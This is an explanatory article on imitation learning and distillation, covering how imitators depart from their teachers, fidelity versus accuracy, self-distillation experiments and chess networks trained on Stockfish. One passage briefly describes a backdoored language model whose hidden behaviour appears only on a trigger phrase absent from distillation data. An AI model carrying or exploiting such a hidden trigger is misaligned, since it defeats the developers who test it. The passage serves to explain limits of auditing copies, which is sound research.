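# When an imitator departs from the policy it was trained to copy

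## What it means for an imitator to depart from its teacher

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying the recorded behaviour of a person or another program. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a rule or a reward, such as steering a car from camera images, moving a robot arm, or giving a small language model some of the abilities of a large one. The copy is rarely exact, and its errors often occur in situations its developers did not test.

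### Policies, teachers and imitators

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probabilities of the possible actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The teacher is the policy whose behaviour generated the training data. The imitator, which many papers call the student, is the model that developers train to reproduce or predict that behaviour.

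In Santana's example, a person uses a keyboard to steer a simulated agent around obstacles towards a target. At every step the computer records the situation (the agent's position and heading, and the obstacles nearby) and the key the person pressed. Behavioural cloning treats this log as a supervised-learning problem, with the situation as the input and the key as the correct answer. The imitator's loss at each recorded step is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability it gave to the person's key a in situation s. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

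Suppose the person goes forward at a certain doorway seven times in ten, turns left twice and stops once. The log records one key press per visit, so the imitator never receives the numbers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It can still recover them from enough visits, because the average loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. One or two visits are too few to distinguish this person from someone who always goes forward.

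A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Distillation means training an imitator on a teacher model's outputs, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two forms of it. In the first, the teacher writes a response and the imitator learns to predict its tokens. Like the keyboard log, the response contains one sampled action per position. In the second, the imitator receives the teacher's full probabilities at each position. After the words "she opened the", it might learn that the teacher gives 0.7 to "door", 0.2 to "window" and 0.1 to "letter", while a sampled text would show only one of the three. The loss in this second form equals the teacher's entropy, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between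 the teacher's and imitator's distributions. Sampled text is easier to get, since anyone who can query a model can collect it.

### Measuring the difference

Take one situation with three possible actions. The teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the imitator's are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and imitator rank the same action first. Here they agree. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and one can compute it as half the sum of the absolute differences: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. The KL divergence from teacher to imitator measures how badly the imitator's distribution predicts samples from the teacher. It is the sum, over all actions, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the imitator's:

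0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions changes the result to about 0.109, so a KL figure means little without its direction.

The three measures can disagree sharply. A teacher at (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) and an imitator at (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) are nearly identical, with a total variation distance of 0.02, yet top-1 agreement counts them as a miss. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that KL divergence has no upper bound. For the earlier teacher at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an imitator at (0.75, 0.25, 0) is closer by total variation than the earlier imitator, at 0.1 against 0.2. But the KL divergence from teacher to imitator is infinite, because the teacher takes the third action one time in ten and the imitator never does. In the opposite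 direction the divergence is only 0.108. According to Song and Zheng, training with forward KL (teacher to imitator) gives weight to every alternative that the teacher supports, while training with reverse KL (imitator to teacher) penalises the imitator for favouring actions to which the teacher gives low probability.

Averaging agreement over many inputs can also hide large differences between models. Li and colleagues took two language models of the same family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, before any distillation between them. Both scored the same 5.24 million token positions in mathematical solutions written by the smaller model. Their top choices for the next token differed at only 13.93% of positions, yet on a sample of the problems the smaller model alone solved 28.4% and the larger one 76.9%. The fifth of positions with the largest divergence accounted for 94% of the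 total divergence. When the researchers then trained smaller models on larger ones in several such pairs, agreement rose, but accuracy did not consistently rise.

All of these measures require probabilities, but an observer often has only actions. Running teacher and imitator once each and counting a different action as a departure is unreliable, because two independent draws from the same policy can differ. For the teacher's policy of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), they differ with probability 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, so a perfect copy would fail this test almost half the time. The imitator at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would fail it 56% of the time, and an observer would need roughly two hundred pairs of draws to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart. An imitator that always took the first action would differ from the teacher's sampled action only 30% of the time, and so would score better than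 the perfect copy.

The remedy is to compare distributions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) argues for this over the common practice of querying a model once, changing the input, querying it again and comparing the two answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) addresses whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises. An auditor draws many completions from a reference copy and many from the service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

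One can also first measure how much the teacher's answers vary. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and recorded, for each run, what fraction of the other runs reached the same final answer. They call the probability that this fraction estimates "rerun consistency". If it is 0.6, a rerun will give a different answer four times in ten, so the same rate of disagreement from an imitator isn't evidence that it is a bad copy.

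### Where a departure can lie

Training reduces the average difference between imitator and teacher, weighted by each situation's share of the data. A situation that makes up one millionth of the data can add at most one millionth to the average total variation distance, even if the imitator and teacher behave completely differently there. We therefore can't tell from a low average error where the remaining error is, but there are four places to look.

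In the simplest case, an imitator departs from its teacher on the same inputs it was trained on. It may be too small to match the teacher, or training may not have found the parameters that would match. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls the second cause an optimisation problem.

An imitator may also match the teacher on the training inputs but differ on new inputs of the same kind. Stanton and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that the data were not enough to tell a faithful imitator from an unfaithful one. Developers can check for this with the usual held-out test, which scores the imitator on data set aside from training.

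The imitator's own actions can also lead it into situations that its training data doesn't cover. The keyboard log contains only places the person steered into. If the imitator misjudges a turn, it may end up in a dead end that the person never entered, and nothing in the log shows how to back out. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use; Santana uses the older name covariate shift. A small error by the imitator is enough to cause it, even if the outside world hasn't changed. Similarly, when an imitator is trained on a teacher's text, it learns to predict each token after a history that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens. Song and Zheng note that a loss that fits the teacher's histories well can leave the imitator poorly supervised on the ones it actually visits. Such errors can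 build on one another, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that in general one mistake can lead to completely different events.

Finally, an imitator may depart from its teacher on inputs that the training data never covered. A language model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that it shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the phrase never occurs in the distillation data, those data are equally consistent with a teacher that has the backdoor and one that does not. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation as a lossy projection because training constrains only the signals that the developers chose to match, on the inputs that they chose to use. Many different policies satisfy those constraints, and which one training produces depends on other things,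 such as the network's design and starting weights. The paper cites MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled code models that rewrites programs without changing their behaviour and then compares the imitator with its teacher. It found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

Good results on training inputs and held-out inputs are weak evidence about the other two places, because the teacher's behaviour and the developers' choice of data determined both sets of inputs. Suppose a held-out test of the keyboard imitator finds an average total variation distance of 0.01. The imitator could match the teacher perfectly in 99% of situations and disagree completely in the remaining 1%. On a route of a hundred steps, that would mean about one wrong move per trip, and the test does not measure what the imitator does after that move. The average sets no limit on the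 disagreement for an input that never occurs in the data.

The situations an imitator creates through its own actions can overlap with inputs its training data didn't cover, since a mistake can lead to a situation that isn't in the data. But the two call for different tests. A developer can find the situations an imitator creates by testing it on-policy, which means letting it act, and asking the teacher what it would have done at each point. To find a departure on an uncovered input, someone first has to think of the input or search for it.

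### Fidelity and performance

Fidelity is how closely an imitator matches its teacher, and performance is how well it does the task. Most published evaluations of distillation report performance, which readers easily mistake for fidelity. Stanton and colleagues separate the two by observing that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. Any imitator that scores higher than its teacher must therefore have departed from it somewhere.

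In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, keeping only players rated below a ceiling. A network trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at a level of about 1500, but only at a very low sampling temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks an action. At 1 the model samples from the distribution it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes its top choice. The researchers explain the gain as a majority vote. The network learns the average of many players' policies, and because individual blunders scatter over many moves, the most probable move is often better than a typical player's choice. They also prove that, in an idealised version of the set-up, sampling from the averaged policy without lowering the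 temperature can never beat the best player in the data. The effect depends on the variety of the players' errors, and a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The same thing happens in the three-action example if the first action is the right one. The teacher is right 70% of the time. An imitator that always takes the first action is right every time, and its total variation distance from the teacher is 0.3. The imitator at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is right only half the time, but it is the better copy by total variation.

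Matching a teacher more closely can also make an imitator perform worse. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) defines a gap between an imitator's error on the true task and its error in matching the teacher, and shows that when imitation is perfect the gap is exactly the teacher's own error. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies small networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. Distillation brought the student closer to its teacher in all 30 pairs tested, cutting the KL divergence by more than half on average, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. But on some groups of jets, where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

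In language models, a student's performance is only weakly linked to how closely it matches its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised the average scores of the smaller models by up to 10%. On the mathematical tasks, however, they found no statistically significant correlation between how well a student performed and how often its answers matched the teacher's. Two later papers, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), start from the premise that a student can do well on the task and still differ substantially from its teacher.

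Shared competence can also look like copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models, trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither was trained to copy it. As a control, they distil a second student, by an identical procedure, from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from student and teacher both being right, and is not evidence that the copying succeeded.

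### Why the difference matters for AI alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and they have long considered imitation a possible safe way to train them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists imitation learning among the alternatives to its own programme but doubts that it could compete in the long run, since even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds many safety benefits in a model that tries only to produce what safe humans would produce. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) goes further, rejecting six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. The appeal of imitation depends on the imitator continuing to act as the human would, including in situations that no human demonstrated.

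A copy may also be used to forecast what an agent will do. Levy and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system depends on the user's ability to predict its behaviour on future inputs. They started their forecasters from the weights of the model they wanted to predict, then trained them to estimate, from a single run, how likely that model was to repeat its answer. Developers could use an imitator in a similar way, consulting it before they let the original act. They would most want its predictions for situations in which the original has not yet acted, but they would have no record of the original's behaviour there to check the copy against.

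## Networks that fail to copy an identical network

The cleanest test of copying is to give the imitator the same architecture as the teacher, with the same layers and number of adjustable weights. In this set-up, known as self-distillation, a perfect copy is possible because the imitator could have the same weights as the teacher. Stanton and colleagues used it to find out how close distillation comes to a perfect copy. They trained their imitators only on the teacher's output probabilities, not on the true labels, so no part of the loss favored departing from the teacher.

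The easy case was LeNet-5, a small five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The researchers trained one LeNet-5, the teacher, on only 200 images, because networks trained on the full set would all have scored above 99% and agreed on almost every image. The teacher got 84% to 86% of the test digits right, which left plenty of mistakes to copy. An identical network, the student, then learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST images and up to 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student chose the same digit as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

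The harder case was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The researchers gave the imitator tens of thousands of extra synthetic images, made by a generative network trained on the same photographs. As they added more, the imitator agreed with its teacher on more of the test images, but always on fewer than 80%. The imitator was more accurate than its teacher when they added few images, and it lost that advantage as it matched the teacher more closely.

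### Ruling out causes

Self-distillation already rules out lack of capacity as the main cause. Even in the harder task of copying an ensemble (a group of networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged), doubling the imitator's depth raised its test agreement with the ensemble by only two or three percentage points.

The failure occurred in several network designs and with both images and text. VGG networks, an older design, never exceeded 85% test agreement. A ResNet-50 copying another ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reached 85.5%. Recurrent text networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative reached 86.5%, even though they had only two answers to choose from.

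That left identifiability (too little information in the training inputs) and optimisation (a failure to fit even those inputs).

If identifiability were the obstacle, more varied inputs should help. The researchers used an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and tried various ways to alter or supplement the images. Blending random pairs of photographs and training the imitator to match the teacher's output on the blend worked best, giving 86% test agreement, against 84.5% for the baseline of ordinary flips and crops. Both figures come from training at a temperature of 4, which makes the less likely categories count for more in the loss. Random noise and photographs of house numbers made the imitator worse than the baseline.

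The imitators may have failed to match their teachers because they were trained on the wrong kind of input. A teacher has already fitted its own training images, so its outputs on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones. To test this, the researchers split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled imitators on that half, the other half or both. Imitators that learned from the other half matched the teacher better, but the best agreement was still only about 85%.

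The researchers then measured how closely the ResNet-56 imitator matched its teacher on the distillation data. With ordinary flips and crops, the two agreed almost perfectly. Agreement fell to 95% when the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images. It fell to 60% when they combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, even though the two networks had the same architecture.

The near-perfect figure is weak evidence of copying, because a ResNet-56 teacher gives the correct label to nearly all its own training images, with high confidence, and any network that learns those labels will agree with it there. On unfamiliar images, the teacher's probabilities are more spread out and harder to reproduce, but they also hold more information about how the teacher differs from other networks. The heavy combination of alterations produced the worst agreement on training inputs but better test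 agreement than some milder alterations.

To study the failure to fit, the researchers moved to a smaller network, ResNet-20, which could not match an identical network on the training inputs even with flips and crops. They also replaced batch normalisation, because it can make two networks with the same weights give different outputs. Agreement on the training inputs was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000, which is far more passes than usual. Adam, a different optimiser, did worse.

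The researchers then started the imitator partway towards the known solution, setting its weights to λ times the teacher's final weights plus (1 − λ) times random weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution that disagreed with the teacher on many inputs. At 0.375, agreement rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A map of the loss showed that the imitators that started closer to the teacher had ended up in the same valley as the teacher, while those that started further away had ended up in a separate one. Starting from the teacher's initial, untrained weights had no such effect, with test agreement of 77.1%, against 77.2% from random weights.

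Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is a root cause of low fidelity. Their evidence is strongest for ResNet-20, which agreed with its teacher on about 77% of test images and only slightly more of the training images, so nearly all of its disagreement was already present on the inputs it had trained on. The larger ResNet-56 matched the teacher much better on its training inputs than on new ones, so identifiability must account for a good part of its error. Adding training inputs reduces that part but makes the teacher harder to fit.

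### Agreement without copying

Competent networks agree on many inputs even when neither has copied the other, so Stanton and colleagues compared their imitator's agreement with its teacher against a control, a second imitator distilled from an independent teacher. The control often agreed with the first imitator's teacher nearly as well as the first imitator did. Most of the raw agreement in those runs would have been there without the copying.

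Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, applied controls of this kind to more than 4,000 models of images, sound and text. One control had the teacher's architecture and starting weights and was trained on the true labels, with the data in a different order. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, this control agreed with the teacher on 84.7% of test images, and the distilled imitator agreed on 84.9%. Both were only about 60% accurate, so the control and the teacher gave the same wrong answer on at least 24% of the images. Networks can therefore share mistakes without distillation.

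The teacher in that experiment had fitted 99.98% of its training images, so its outputs contained little information beyond the labels. The researchers then trained a new teacher on heavily altered images, and it fitted only 84% of them. Distillation from this teacher had a clear effect, with the imitator disagreeing with its teacher on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the control.

Much of the extra agreement was on the teacher's errors. In the runs that depended most on the teacher's signal, distillation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on images it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as a safety concern, since distillation may amplify a teacher's faults. Some of the difference is to be expected, because a competent control already agrees with the teacher on most images the teacher gets right, which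 leaves less room for improvement.

### How an imperfect copy can beat its teacher

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that an imitator's departures from its teacher follow a pattern. In more than 20 combinations of networks and data, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and the imitator gave to the teacher's preferred answer on each input. On images where the teacher was unsure, the imitator was typically even less sure. On many text tasks, the imitator was more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. Both patterns appeared in self-distillation, and often on the training data.

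The researchers trace this to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, which learns strong patterns in the data sooner than weak ones. In a linear model that trains for time t, the fraction it has learned of a pattern of strength λ is

1 − e^(−λt)

The imitator learns from the teacher's incomplete version of each pattern, so the fraction of a pattern it learns is the fraction the teacher learned multiplied by the fraction of the teacher's version that the imitator learns. Suppose the teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 39% of a weak one. An imitator that trains for the same length of time learns 90% of the strong pattern and 15% of the weak one. If the weak patterns are mostly accidents of the training sample, the imitator will predict new cases better without them. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the effect for linear regression and observed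 the same bias in small neural networks. The explanation is plausible for large networks but less certain.

Some of the benefit may not come from the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for every category, while still training on the true labels. On photographs of house numbers, the best of these networks were 95.7% accurate, against 95.4% for distillation from the teacher and 95.2% for the independently trained control. The equal probabilities contained no information but still helped, presumably by discouraging overconfidence. This effect can't fully explain the benefit to Stanton and colleagues' imitators, which trained only on the teacher's outputs.

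A single teacher of the same design has little to offer that the imitator could not have learned from the labels, so departing from it costs little. An ensemble is different. Its members make partly different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them, and the result is more accurate than a single network. An imitator that departs from an ensemble is more likely to be giving up a correct answer. When Stanton and colleagues replaced the single ResNet-56 teacher with three, fidelity and accuracy rose together as they added data. Their results on film reviews (IMDB) and ImageNet show the change from one teacher to several, with a single network as the imitator throughout:

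| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Imitator's accuracy | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The imitator is more accurate than a single teacher but less accurate than an ensemble. It agrees more often with larger ensembles, possibly because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely answers. But even with an ensemble, an imitator that matches its teacher more closely isn't always more accurate. In the split-data experiment, imitators distilled on the teacher's own half of the images were more accurate than those distilled on the unseen half, although they matched the teacher less well.

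Verbii and Lee (2026), in *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar reversal in small language models. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each pair of models, they compared the teacher with a model of the imitator's size trained only on the reference answers. When the teacher's perplexity was only 0.10 lower, none of their distillation methods beat training on the reference answers, and the method that matched the teacher most closely was not the best. In a pair of larger models, where the teacher's perplexity was 1.49 lower, the two methods that matched the teacher most closely also performed best. The better of the two cut perplexity from 11.1 to 9.9, close to the teacher's 9.6. The second result comes from one pair of models and one dataset, and the sizes of both models changed along with the teacher's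 lead.

### Later tests of the 2021 conclusions

If optimisation limits fidelity, an imitator should still disagree with its teacher on some inputs however much data it gets. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten categories) containing about six million images. They trained teachers on 60,000 images and gave imitators up to 20 times as many. The difference between agreement on training inputs and agreement on test inputs shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, but both converged to a value below 100%, even when the imitator was larger than the teacher.

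This supports Stanton and colleagues' view that more data would not be enough. With more data, the error from unseen inputs shrinks, leaving a failure to match the teacher on inputs the imitator has trained on. The researchers caution that they had not tuned the training settings, which were especially unsuitable for the smaller networks, so better training might raise the limit.

They also gave imitators much less data than the teacher had. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a network trained on labels scored 35%, and the same network trained by distillation scored 61%. Softening the labels without a teacher added less than half a percentage point. The uninformative targets that worked well for Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore do not replace a teacher when data are scarce.

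Across dataset sizes, the gain from distillation rose with the gain in agreement. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the 2021 finding that fidelity and accuracy can diverge. The two results are compatible, because Stanton and colleagues saw fidelity reduce accuracy when the teacher was no better than its imitator. A teacher trained on ten times the data is much better, so an imitator has more to gain from following it. The correlation is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The comparison was with networks trained on labels, not with an imitator of an independent teacher, so the agreement could come from both networks getting the right answers rather than from copying.

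Other studies support the narrower conclusion that good performance is not a sign of good copying. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) tested several pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10. The accuracy gains were concentrated in the ResNet-34 imitators, but top-1 agreement was about the same for every pair. Ramesh and colleagues distilled language models and looked at six mathematical test sets separately. They found no significant correlation between performance and agreement with the teacher on four of the sets, and a negative correlation on the other two (−0.63 and −0.37). Similarity in wording between the teacher's and imitator's written reasoning did not predict performance either.

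The teacher's signal still mattered in those experiments. When the researchers added heavy noise to a 3-billion-parameter teacher's outputs, the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter imitator on the mathematical tasks fell from 56% to 6%. So an imitator can depend on its teacher to learn a task without becoming a close copy. But the correlations are a rougher test than self-distillation, because they pool imitators of several sizes, and smaller models gained much more from distillation than larger ones. They also do not show whether optimisation or identifiability caused the imperfect copying.

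A copy can also give the right answers with the wrong degree of uncertainty. Stanton and colleagues found that, among imitators of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to how often it was right. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* studies imitators trained without the teacher's probabilities. In its experiments, copies of DistilGPT2, a small language model, learned from the larger GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. The imitators' answers varied less than the teacher's. With only one answer per question, a model can always lower its loss by giving that answer more probability, and the data don't show what else the teacher might have written.

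This is a kind of identifiability problem that Stanton and colleagues had avoided by giving their imitators full probabilities. As expected for such a problem, giving the imitators five sampled answers per question instead of one made their variability follow the teacher's more closely, although the correlation was still low (R² rose from 0.07 to 0.14). The narrowing did not always occur. In another experiment in the same work, with the training answers and starting weights held fixed, the imitators' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, and small image classifiers kept almost exactly their teacher's level of uncertainty even when they learned only from its top choice.

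Starting weights mattered for the language models too. Adding a little noise to DistilGPT2's weights before distillation made it less similar to the teacher and made separately trained imitators differ more from one another. The same noise had little effect on small feed-forward networks. The language-model result fits the 2021 finding that an imitator's starting weights can determine which solution it reaches, and it means that the result of one distillation run may not predict the next well. But when 20 imitators started from identical weights and trained on identical answers, they were almost indistinguishable.

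## Chess networks trained to copy a search engine

A network that imitates a chess engine may be unable to copy it perfectly, because the engine is a different kind of program. When an image network copies another of the same design, a perfect copy exists even if training fails to find it. The chess engine Stockfish uses a small neural network to estimate who is winning in a position, and a programmed search procedure to apply that estimate to positions that could arise many moves later. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without search.

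### How the networks learned from Stockfish

The ChessBench dataset contains about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of c centipawns into a win percentage:

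win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c))

An advantage of three pawns becomes a win percentage of 75%, and ten pawns becomes 97.5%. The range from 0% to 100% was divided into 128 equal bands, and networks of up to 270 million parameters were trained to predict the band for a given position and move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted win percentage.

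The table compares these networks with their teacher and with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two engines that learned by playing against themselves. Elo is a rating scale for playing strength. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
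| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full engine | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, full engine | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher. By the standard Elo formula, the teacher would score about 91% in a match between them. The transformer failed about 460 of 10,000 puzzles, while the teacher failed about 20.

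The teacher, rated 2711, was weaker than Stockfish normally is because it had to spend the same time on hopeless moves as on promising ones. Stockfish reached 2935 with about the same total time, 1.5 seconds per position, when it could divide that time unevenly among moves. An imitator can only be expected to match the teacher, which produced its labels.

### Agreement on moves

In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks, each with 9 million parameters, on data from one million games and measured how often each chose the teacher's top move. The first learned the win percentage of each move, as in the main experiment. The second learned only the win percentage of each position, and chose the move that led to the worst position for the opponent. The third learned by behavioural cloning, with the teacher's best move as the only label.

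| Training target | Same move as teacher | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Best move only (behavioural cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% |

These agreement figures understate how faithfully the networks copy the teacher. When several moves tied for the highest value, the researchers chose one arbitrarily as the teacher's move, so some disagreements are harmless. Agreement is also a poor measure of playing strength. The cloned network matched the teacher nearly as often as the network trained on position values, but it solved far fewer puzzles and was 257 Elo points weaker in a tournament between the three networks.

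The network trained on move values had more training data, since each position has about 30 legal moves and each move has its own label. When the researchers gave all three networks 40 million labels, the two value networks were about equally strong, and the cloned network was still about 250 points behind. The researchers suspect that the best-move label contains too little information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the queen. They expect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. A difference in computation may also contribute to the gap, because the cloned network runs once per turn, while the value networks run once for every legal move.

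### Draws by repetition

A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The transformer's input is a standard text code for a single position, which includes the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and move counters, but not the earlier positions. Two games can therefore produce the same input even though a certain move would complete a third repetition in only one of them. The transformer must give the same answer in both games, however large it is and however long it trains. Stockfish can tell them apart because it receives the moves played so far. The transformer could not have learned the difference from ChessBench, because the researchers removed duplicate positions and so kept no separate labels for different histories.

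As a workaround, the researchers added a rule outside the network. If a move would trigger the draw, the program sets that move's win percentage to 50% before choosing. The rule supplies the missing information without changing the network, which fits the diagnosis that the problem is in the input. But the rule covers only the next move, so the network still can't avoid positions in which the opponent can force a repetition later. That would require both the game's history and some ability to look ahead.

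Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench by behavioural cloning and saw the same weakness. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network drew 5% of its games, while the Stockfish versions drew between 1% and 3% of theirs. The network drew considerably more often against people and programs on Lichess.

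### Forced mates with the same label

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such results to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in twenty received the same label. The division into bands also grouped these mates with other winning positions, because the conversion formula puts any advantage above about 13 pawns in the top band.

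A slow winning move does no harm by itself, but the network chooses each move with no record of what it was doing before. It may start one winning plan, then another, and get no closer to checkmate. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it played a different check that led to mate in five, with no guarantee that it would follow that plan on the next move. The longer such a game lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake or a draw.

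This fault would not show up in the training loss. The labels no longer distinguish shorter mates from longer ones, so even a perfect network's predictions would not favor the shorter mate.

The workaround used Stockfish, the teacher, to choose among the network's five best moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's own evaluation confirmed this. This restores the missing mate distances, but it also restores search and a consistent plan, so it is weak evidence about the cause. A cleaner test would keep the network and change only the labels, for example by giving shorter mates slightly higher values.

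*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test with a different system, a network called SOLIS trained on five million ChessBench positions. SOLIS represents each position as a point in an abstract space, placing positions with similar win percentages close together, and favours moves that lead towards the winning region. Unlike the earlier transformers, it searches three to five plies ahead, where a ply is one player's move.

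SOLIS shows both faults. In one of the published games it reached a winning endgame and allowed a draw by repetition. In another it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row and still drew. It was trained quite differently, but with the same position code as input and the same merged labels. This supports the view that the faults come from the data, and it shows that a short search does not remove them.

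The largest transformer had a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Indecision may also help to explain this gap, because humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network time to make mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues offer two other explanations. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

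### Results that require a search

The third departure is harder to trace. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for a quiet position as for a complicated one. Stockfish can search a line of play until it determines whether a sacrifice works, but the transformer has to estimate this from patterns in the current position.

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero show how much search can improve play, because each played with the same kind of network both with and without search. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. Both gains are close to the 412 points that separate the transformer from its teacher. This suggests that missing search could account for a gap of that size, though it doesn't prove that it does so for the transformer.

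The transformer's errors fit this explanation. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master level and above to study its games. Most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder, such as a bishop capture that lost a piece to a simple pawn advance. In another game, the network favoured capturing a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish and the masters judged the opponent's position to be better. One move later, the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's. Playing the move had brought the consequences one step closer, which may have been enough for the network's evaluation to reflect them.

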